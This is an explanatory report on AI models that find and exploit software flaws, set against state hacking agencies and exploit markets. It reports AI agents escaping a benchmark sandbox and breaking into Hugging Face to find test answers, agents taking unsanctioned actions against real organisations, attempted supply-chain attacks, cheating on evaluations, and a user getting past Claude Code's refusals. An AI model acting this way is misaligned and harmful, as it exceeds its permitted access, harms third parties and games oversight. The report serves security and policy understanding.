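# AI models that can hack, and whether states already have the same capability

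## Software flaws, exploits and the agencies that collect them

Hacking a computer means making it do something its owner has not authorised, and much of it relies on mistakes in software. Until recently people had to find those mistakes themselves, with some help from automated tests. In 2026 general-purpose AI models, the kind that write code and answer questions, became good enough at programming to find such mistakes on their own and write attacks that use them. On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not release one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave about fifty companies and software maintainers access so that they could search their own products first (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October it was also offering Mythos models to security professionals who qualified for access.

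Some specialists were less impressed. James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, wrote in CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* that the major signals intelligence nations "have likely had similar capabilities for years". Signals intelligence agencies, such as the American National Security Agency (NSA) and the British GCHQ, intercept communications and break into computers.

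The two questions are how far the models can go in finding and exploiting flaws, and whether the agencies could already do as much before the public heard about the models' abilities. Neither answer means much without the other. If a few states could already break into nearly anything they chose, a model with the same skill changes little for them but a great deal for everyone else. If they could not, a private company had, for a while, a capability that no government had.

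### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a cryptographic scheme that someone could use to break its security. Many bugs, such as a program printing the wrong date, are not vulnerabilities because they don't help anyone break in. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Buchanan points out in *Nobody But Us*, a 2017 paper on American signals intelligence, that even an owner who follows good security practice and installs every update will struggle to keep out an intruder who has a zero-day.

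A vulnerability is fixed with a patch, a corrected piece of the program that each user has to install. The patching delay, the time between a patch's release and its installation, varies enormously. A web browser forces a restart after some days and is then safe, whereas the systems that run critical infrastructure may go months or years without stopping. This contrast comes from ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a 2026 conversation between Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Sulmeyer describes successful hacking as a race in which the attacker has to use a flaw before the defenders can find it, fix it and spread the fix.

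An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Ho (2026) explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* that finding the flaw and building the exploit are different jobs, and an attacker needs both. Between the two, security researchers often write a "proof of concept", a small demonstration, typically a crash, that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. This intermediate stage causes confusion in news coverage. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that such a demonstration does not show that an attacker could do harm with the flaw. Getting from a crash to control of the machine can take far more work than finding the flaw did, and sometimes nobody manages it.

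People who find a flaw and want it repaired usually follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a patch, and then publish the details. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which human reviewers check the most serious reports before the maker receives them and the company sets a limit of 90 plus 45 days. Such a deadline puts pressure on the maker. Sulmeyer complained that when he was in government, officials would warn a company about a flaw and then see no urgency about repairing it.

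An exploit is only one part of an attack. In 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gave a rare public talk on how such operations work. Schneier (2016) reproduces his list of phases in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*. The intruder studies the target, gets in, secures a lasting foothold, brings in tools, moves from the first machine to the ones that hold something of value, and collects what is there. If the aim is sabotage, the last step is to cause damage. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the example of Ukraine's power grid, where Russian operators first broke in quietly to map the networks and only later used that knowledge to cut off electricity in parts of the country. Stuxnet, the malicious code that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, also began with a silent intrusion. It used at least five zero-days, which Buchanan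 calls unprecedented for a single operation.

Stuxnet is not typical, though. Joyce told his audience that on big corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day", and that stealing passwords is often the better method. The NSA has an interest in playing down its stock of zero-days, but commercial evidence supports his claim. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that weak identity controls, such as those that let an intruder log in with a stolen password, played a material part in almost 90 percent of the cases it investigated. Such figures include only detected intrusions, however, and operations that use a good zero-day are among the least likely to be detected.

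### Why the work needed experts

In its April statement, Anthropic attributes the long life of many flaws to the fact that finding and exploiting them took expertise held by "only a few skilled security experts". Such expertise is scarce partly because important programs are large and many people have already checked them. Carlini and colleagues note that almost all the trivial bugs in heavily audited code are gone, so those that remain are hard to find. Automated testing helps up to a point. The standard technique, fuzzing, runs a program on millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. Because a fuzzer has no understanding of the code, it can run a faulty line many times without producing the unusual combination of conditions that triggers the fault.

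Exploits are harder still, because makers of operating systems, browsers and phones have added layers of defence, expecting some flaws to get through. One vulnerability might let an attacker disturb only a single web page. To take over the device, the attacker then needs a second flaw to get out of the browser and perhaps a third to gain full privileges, with each step preparing the next in what is known as a chain. Cheng and colleagues observe that an attacker may get only one attempt at a real target, so buyers care a great deal about how reliably an exploit works. Few people can build such exploits, and Buchanan wrote in 2017 that researchers discovered comparatively few zero-days each year.

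### Why a model that writes code can also break it

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Anthropic's Mythos Preview to hack, and they attribute its skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". To debug a program, a programmer has to work out what the code does and find the input for which that differs from what its author intended. Someone hunting for vulnerabilities does the same work, but concentrates on the inputs that an attacker could choose and asks what the attacker would gain. Repairing a flaw takes the same understanding, and Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at patching also made it better at exploiting. A developer would therefore find it hard to train the useful skill without the dangerous one, so most of the effort at control goes into deciding who may use a model and which requests it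 will refuse.

Even a model that is skilled with code may well be wrong if it can only answer questions, reading a file and naming a suspicious line. Running the model as an agent makes a larger difference. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In the setup that Carlini and colleagues describe, the agent works in a sealed-off computing environment that contains the program and its source code. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It then adjusts and tries again until it can either report a flaw with evidence or report that it found none.

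Running the program gives the agent a check from outside the model. Language models make things up, and a maintainer who receives many reports of imaginary flaws will soon stop reading them. For some common kinds of error, standard tools can tell a real fault from an imagined one without human judgement, so the agent can discard its own mistakes before anybody sees them. An operator can also run many copies at once on different parts of a program, and have another copy sort the serious findings from the trivial. Human experts can do all of this, and the best still do some of it better, but an organisation cannot hire a thousand experts for a weekend. Lewis, who doubts that Mythos offers the leading states much that is new, describes the change as the substitution of machines for labour.

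### What the agencies do, and what they buy

Signals intelligence began with tapped wires and intercepted radio. Its move into computers drew much comment after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked NSA documents in 2013. Bellovin, in *By Any Means Possible*, finds the move unsurprising because intelligence agencies have only ever judged a method by whether it works and what it costs. Hacking does well on both counts once most communications are encrypted. Buchanan quotes the cryptographer Adi Shamir's rule that cryptography is "usually bypassed, not broken". An agency that controls somebody's phone can read the messages on the screen without attacking the encryption.

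The NSA leads this work for the United States, alongside the military's Cyber Command, and shares much of it with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance. Buchanan put the NSA's 2017 budget at more than $10 billion. Most governments now run offensive operations to steal secrets or disrupt adversaries. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) counts the United States among the earliest and most prolific, partly because it found and used zero-days. Buchanan reports that American agencies looked for them by intercepting the error reports that Windows computers send over the internet when a program crashes, hoping that a crash would point to a usable flaw.

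An agency that finds a zero-day can use it or report it, but reporting it largely gives up the use, because the maker will issue a patch and careful targets will install it. Buchanan thinks a government with a strong method of attack would also want the method kept quiet "so that people don't go looking for it". But secrecy leaves the agency's own country exposed. During the Second World War, the Americans could attack the German Enigma machine and protect their own cipher machine, SIGABA, without either task interfering with the other. Today an adversary's ministry and the hospitals in the agency's own country run the same operating system, so a flaw left open in one is open in both. The United States has a formal process for weighing whether to report a flaw. Daniel and Healey write that some flaws looked so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted the maker to know.

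Agencies also buy zero-days and exploits from a small number of brokers, who pay researchers for them. Some brokers publish their price lists. In 2019, the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an Android phone and $2 million for the iPhone equivalent (CERT-EU, 2019). By early 2026 prices were well above that. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed the public lists and found that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates with a $30 million acquisition programme, was offering $5 million for Android and $5 million to $7 million for iPhone "zero-click" chains, which work without any action by the phone's owner. A chain for the Chrome browser that needs one click from the victim fetched $2 million to $3 million. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for phone chains. SecurityWeek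 reported that the firm claims to work with government organisations in Russia and describes its end user as "a non-NATO country".

These are advertised maximums, and brokers advertise partly to attract attention, so the lists are weak evidence of what any buyer paid. The price trend is easier to believe, because SecurityWeek ties the demand for chains to better defences on phones, which make a single flaw less and less useful. Through this market, a government with money but few experts of its own can still obtain first-rate exploits, though at these prices it will not buy them by the hundred.

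### "Nobody but us"

American agencies have had a rule of thumb, called NOBUS for "nobody but us", for deciding which flaws they can safely keep. Buchanan explains that when attack and defence conflict, the United States tries to close every way in except those so difficult or inaccessible that only it can use them. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the standard example of a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers in the basement to use. Hardly anyone else can use such a weakness, and Hayden saw no legal or ethical duty to have it patched.

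Hayden's example is favourable because the barrier is physical. Rivals cannot easily hide or improvise four acres of supercomputers, and an agency can make a fair guess at who has them. With a flaw in ordinary software, the barrier is knowledge, and the secret lasts only until someone with enough skill examines the same code. The agency has to estimate how many such people its rivals employ and where they are looking, and Buchanan concedes that this is hard to judge for another country. A model that can search code cheaply adds another unknown to that estimate. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, thought the whole exercise "prone to both hubris and optimism" well before such models existed.

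In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put 300 megabytes of attack code on the internet, and specialists soon traced it to the NSA. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) counts fifteen exploits, several of them apparently zero-days in Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet security products that American companies relied on. The code was probably stolen in 2013, so the leak offers a rough test of whether the NSA alone knew about these flaws. Schneier, writing in response to the leak, notes that other people had independently found and fixed some of them in the three years between, and he concludes that the NSA had been wrong to think itself alone. But others had stayed unknown for all that time, so the agency's guess was sometimes reasonable. The theft exposed those remaining flaws, and attackers were using the published vulnerabilities within 24 hours of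 the release.

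## What current AI models can do in finding and exploiting flaws

How long an agency can keep a flaw secret now depends partly on whether an AI model could find it too. Public evidence of what the models can do comes from the companies that build them, a British government institute that tests them, and a few outside reviewers. It covers three abilities: finding a flaw, building an exploit for it, and carrying out the many later steps of an intrusion. These abilities have advanced at different rates, and some of the disagreement over Claude Mythos Preview arose because people were talking about different ones.

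### Finding flaws

In the weeks before the April announcement, a small team at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in open-source software and, offline, in some commercial programs. Carlini and colleagues report that it found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years and allowed an outsider to crash the machine over the network. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which nearly every large video service uses. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

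Anthropic began testing Mythos Preview on previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, because the model had solved nearly all of the company's older tests, which used known flaws. Zero-days also have no published answer that a model could simply remember. When the team gave Mythos Preview old flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

The search was cheap compared with expert labour. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it in advance, so the fair price is the cost of all thousand runs. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. However, Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into an attack. The model also found a real flaw in a program that keeps the customers of a shared cloud server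 apart, but could not build a working exploit.

Anthropic says it has found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. It hired security professionals to check the model's severity ratings, and they reviewed 198 of the reports. They gave the same rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if the pattern holds, the full set contains more than a thousand critical flaws. The pattern may not hold, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. Agreement on a flaw's severity also does not show that anyone could exploit it.

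When Anthropic published its assessment, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws. The company therefore withheld the details of the rest, and outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust. To partly address this, it published digital fingerprints of some of the documents. Once a maker has fixed a flaw and Anthropic has released its report, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company held that exact document in April. Until then the fingerprint proves nothing about the contents, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could be empty.

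Most of the flaws described in the April results are errors in how a program handles memory, which standard tools can confirm. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that skips a check, are rarely as easy to confirm. Anthropic's list includes a logic flaw in Linux, but the April results are much weaker evidence about how well models find logic flaws than about how well they find memory errors.

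### The case that Mythos was overhyped

Sceptics soon argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* includes the complaint that outsiders could not try the model and that it was unclear "what role humans played" in the discoveries. Carlini and colleagues answer part of this, writing that the model found almost all the flaws without help after an initial request to look for one. People chose the programs, built the set-up and checked the worst findings, but did not steer the search. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about Mythos had been criticised as alarmist, was less sure, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

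A more serious objection is that older models might have found the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. Ho, who reviewed the public evidence in June for the research group Epoch AI, looked at how many high and critical flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. In April the number was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. Either a better model or more spending could explain the increase. Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in credits to finding such flaws through Project Glasswing, and a surge in spending would raise the count even if the new model were no better than the old one.

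Earlier models were good at finding flaws. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. The newer Mythos Preview was tried on curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet and one of the most heavily audited in the world. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems to a "higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools had. Ho infers that those tools had already caught nearly everything Mythos Preview could have caught. That seems right for curl, but few maintainers clean up their code so thoroughly before a new model is tried on it.

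The most widely circulated objection came from AISLE, a security startup with its own scanning system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models "recovered much of the same analysis". Fort concludes that the advantage lies more in the system around the model, which has human security expertise built into it, than in the model itself. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but others can easily repeat its experiment, unlike Anthropic's.

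Critics replied that the small models had been given a lot of help. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the models received the relevant part of the code, a description of the kind of flaw to look for, and hints. Mythos Preview had started from a whole program. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to handing someone a needle and a single straw. The commenter also noted that the small models had recognised the flaw in 18 of 18 trials but had also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 trials where there was none.

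If one function in a thousand contains a flaw, a scanner that wrongly flags two out of every three sound functions will produce about 666 false alarms for each real find, and someone has to read them all. Eighteen trials are too few to establish the true false-alarm rate, but even a rate ten times lower would leave more than sixty false alarms per find.

AISLE has a fair answer to the complaint that it pointed the small models to the flawed code. Anthropic's own set-up also divides the work. The model first ranks the files by how likely they are to contain something interesting, and then each copy concentrates on one file. If a cheap system can cut a program into pieces and show every piece to a small model, nobody has to know in advance where the flaw is. That leaves the problem of false alarms, which AISLE examined in a follow-up study, *System Over Model*. It ran six models on code with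 known flaws and on patched versions of the same code, to see whether its system would also avoid false alarms. *System Over Model* reports that some very small models were surprisingly good at this. The small-model result is still evidence that recognising a flaw no longer takes a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), but it is much weaker evidence that a small model alone could have done what Mythos Preview did in April.

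Ho similarly thinks that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already good and its advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which findings matter. Companies that used it through Glasswing mostly agree. Mozilla compared it with elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

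### Building exploits

The evidence for a real jump is much better for exploits. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox 147 into working exploits. The flaws were in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts.

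These figures count successful attempts, not different ways into Firefox, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version. The test also left out the sandbox, the barrier around a web page, so an attacker targeting an ordinary Firefox user would have needed further exploits. Still, both models faced the same simplified target, so the target does not explain the difference between 2 and 181. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a browser into an attack that escaped the sandbox.

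In another test, Anthropic ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the results on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the second, but each reached the third level only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and it took full control of ten separate, fully patched targets.

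Ten successes in 7,000 runs can be enough for an attacker, because the runs are cheap and failures on a private copy of the software have no other consequences. Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview flaws that were already public, and it turned them into exploits without help. One for Linux took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They say such work has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. This result is striking but anecdotal, because Anthropic does not say how often such requests failed.

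Ho combined about fifteen benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) into a single index to see whether the jump went beyond Anthropic's own tests. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models build exploits. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

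Some critics also called the concern about Mythos Preview hype, arguing that GPT-5.5 could do everything it could and had caused no catastrophe. On the British institute's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, Digital Today reported. Ho points out that some of the comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the tests had become too easy to distinguish strong models. Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

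By September even ExploitBench was too easy. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and gives the model a description and the patch for each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Part of that score came from memory. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw in the same software, and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. The model scored 39 percent on this version, according to the commentary noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. During the same test the model found two zero-days it had not been asked to find and used them in its exploits.

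The most realistic outside test of GPT-6 Astra covers both finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave the model 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, each with a concrete goal and no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra also found new zero-days, including one in a widely used database program that let an outsider run commands on the server.

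Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is hard for a model. The exception is the top category, "Elite", in which neither model solved any challenges.

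OpenAI nevertheless ranked GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model can meet that threshold by building working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both can be right, since "hardened" covers a wide range of protection and OpenAI also relied on its own experts, who tested the model against protected browsers and operating systems. But the "Critical" label brings stricter safeguards, so a cautious company has reason to apply it early. Irregular's result is better evidence of the model's limits.

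Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that both models match or exceed Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, across its internal cyber tests.

### Carrying an intrusion through a network

To measure what a model can do once an exploit has got it into one machine, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising and scoring attacks. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent has to steal protected data from an internal database, which involves exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

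Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is the equivalent of several hundred books, covering what the model reads, its reasoning and the commands it types. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first results for Mythos Preview. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Progress had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, so AISI expects a larger budget would have brought better results.

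The simulated company was an easy target. The agent started inside the network, nobody was watching for intruders, and common defensive tools were missing. The agent also wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once inside, but AISI cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the test provided little evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery.

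That limit lasted about a month. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the industrial one. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's performance as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models. With ten attempts per model, the difference between 3 and 6 could be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the "Cooling Tower" completions, because no model had completed it before.

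As of late October, AISI's blog listed no range scores for GPT-6 Astra or the Fable 5 models. The nearest substitute for those models is CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular that several developers use. Ho confirmed with Irregular in June that the different companies' scores were comparable. The share of runs completed was 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5. Irregular's later figures are 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

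One ability, avoiding detection, barely improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on Irregular's short evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most tests have rewarded models for reaching the goal without penalizing activity that could reveal them. Avoiding such activity is most of the difficulty for an intruder who wants to stay in a network for years.

### How fast the models are improving

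AISI also tracks the length of task that models can handle. It has a collection of short, self-contained hacking problems and assigns each the time that a human expert would need. From a model's success rates it then estimates the "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The last step is to fit a curve through the best models at each date, on the assumption that the horizon grows exponentially:

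$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the time since then in months, and $d$ is the doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

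The test was too easy for the two models. Its longest problem takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. With so few failures, AISI cannot tell at what problem length the models' reliability would begin to drop.

There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figure. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the problems and used estimates for the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allowed on the ranges, so that old and new models would be comparable. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI later found that raising such caps changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so any doubling time applies only to the cap used to measure it.

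The evidence for the general pace is stronger. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. AISI also compares it with work by METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, whose results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period. Real intrusions are messier than these problems, so a model with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily take over any job that lasts an expert 12 hours. Still, a judgement about what models cannot do may be out of date within a few months. That includes judgements about freely downloadable models, which AISI found to be following some months behind.

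Cheating also makes test scores less reliable. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that looks up an answer or tampers with the scoring gets credit for a skill it has not shown, although in a hacking test the cheating can itself be hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was running several of its models on ExploitGym, the benchmark mentioned above, which tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they got out, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Over several days they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. No human told them to do either. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI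 was running with fewer safeguards than its public products have, was mainly responsible.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Ho that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow the kind of takeover the test requires. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed among themselves. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, and some inferred that Hugging Face had them. By then, most already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they predicted a stricter check than OpenAI was using. The break-in therefore did not raise their scores.

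An independent investigation by METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, and the board carried more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered actions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents divided the work, with some looking for flaws and others for passwords, and shared what they learned.

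The incident provides some of what is missing from the ranges, because Hugging Face is a working company with real security, and nobody had designed its network to be beatable. The agents found login credentials that users had accidentally left in public, used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers, and worked their way up to administrator-level control in several parts of the network. They used all three abilities in one attack. The exposed credentials gave them an early foothold, which supports what Rob Joyce of the NSA had told his audience ten years earlier about passwords.

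The Hugging Face intrusion is poor evidence that AI agents can avoid detection. The agents had caused an outage inside OpenAI before they reached Hugging Face. They got in each other's way, and some left traces in public datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, within a week of its start. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the outage in July did not understand its significance, and the company connected its agents with the break-in only on July 20. The agents broke in despite these signs, but a human team that was as easy to notice could hardly have counted on the same luck. OpenAI was also paying for the enormous amount of computing the agents used, which a criminal group could not have matched cheaply.

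AISI then had its own incident. While it was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, agents took what AISI describes as unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software the victims depend on. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

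## How cheaper attacks change the contest between attackers and defenders

Finding a flaw helps both intruders and the software's maker, so better models do not automatically favour either side. Much depends on who acts on the results first and how many machines are still vulnerable by then. Commentary on Mythos often conflates four changes: flaws may cost less to find, attackers may need less time to turn a published fix into an exploit, one attacker may be able to handle more targets at once, and people with less skill may be able to attack. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, if flaws became cheap to find but stayed hard to exploit, software makers would gain more than intruders.

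### Which changes have good evidence

The public evidence is strongest for the lower cost of finding flaws. Anthropic's searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg found real flaws on known budgets. The saving is real, but its size is unknown because nobody has published what a human team would have spent to find the same flaws, and brokers' price lists cover only finished exploit chains.

There is also good evidence that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw very soon after it is fixed. A patch reveals roughly where the flaw was, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. On July 17, 2026, WordPress, a program that runs many of the world's websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let outsiders take over a site without a password. According to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later. It is harder to say how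 much of this speed comes from AI. Attackers were quick before these models existed, as with the NSA code that the Shadow Brokers leaked, although in that case they didn't have to write the exploits themselves. The clearest sign that AI can shorten the time from patch to attack is still Anthropic's own test, in which Mythos Preview built a Linux exploit from a published flaw in under a day.

The evidence that one attacker can now handle more targets consists of a handful of cases. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which a single operator used ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to survey hundreds of servers. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator got past the refusals in 40 minutes. CSIS also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89 percent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. That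 number would rise as more attackers started using AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed flat.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that attackers need less skill. CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* reports that Mythos Preview narrowed the gap between amateurs and mid-level hackers in AISI's tests. But AISI ran the model by itself on problems of graded difficulty. A trial comparing beginners given the model with beginners without it would be much more convincing.

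The malicious code that criminals have bought from AI services looks poor. One service, Xanthorox AI, sells code with instructions for as little as $300, but CSIS notes that such code often contains serious errors that unskilled buyers fail to notice. Two strains of ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) had the same encryption mistakes because both came from templates written by the same criminal chatbot. Anthropic's engineers, who had no security training, did better and got a working exploit overnight, but they were professional programmers using a frontier model, not typical novices.

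### What a faster exploit is worth

A small calculation shows how the speed of attackers and the speed of patching interact. Suppose that a maker releases a fix and that, every $h$ days, owners install it on half of the machines still without it. After $t$ days, the share of machines still open to attack is

$$U(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If owners patch half of the remaining machines every 14 days ($h$ = 14), an attacker who needs 21 days to build an exploit ($t$ = 21) finds about 35 percent of machines unpatched, and an attacker who needs 1 day finds about 95 percent. If owners then patch seven times faster, so that $h$ is 2 days, the quick attacker still finds about 71 percent unpatched, twice the share the slow attacker found before. Only the ratio of $t$ to $h$ matters, so to hold the quick attacker to 35 percent, owners would have to patch half of the remaining machines every 16 hours.

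That looks like a clear loss for the defenders, but it assumes that the attacker can strike every open machine on the day the exploit is ready. Someone who has to work through targets one by one cares more about how long machines stay open after that day. Averaged over all the machines, the exposed time in days is

$$E = \frac{h}{\ln 2}\cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

| Time for owners to patch half the remaining machines | Exploit ready after | Share unpatched on that day | Average exposed days per machine |
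|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21 days | 35% | 7.1 |
| 14 days | 1 day | 95% | 19.2 |
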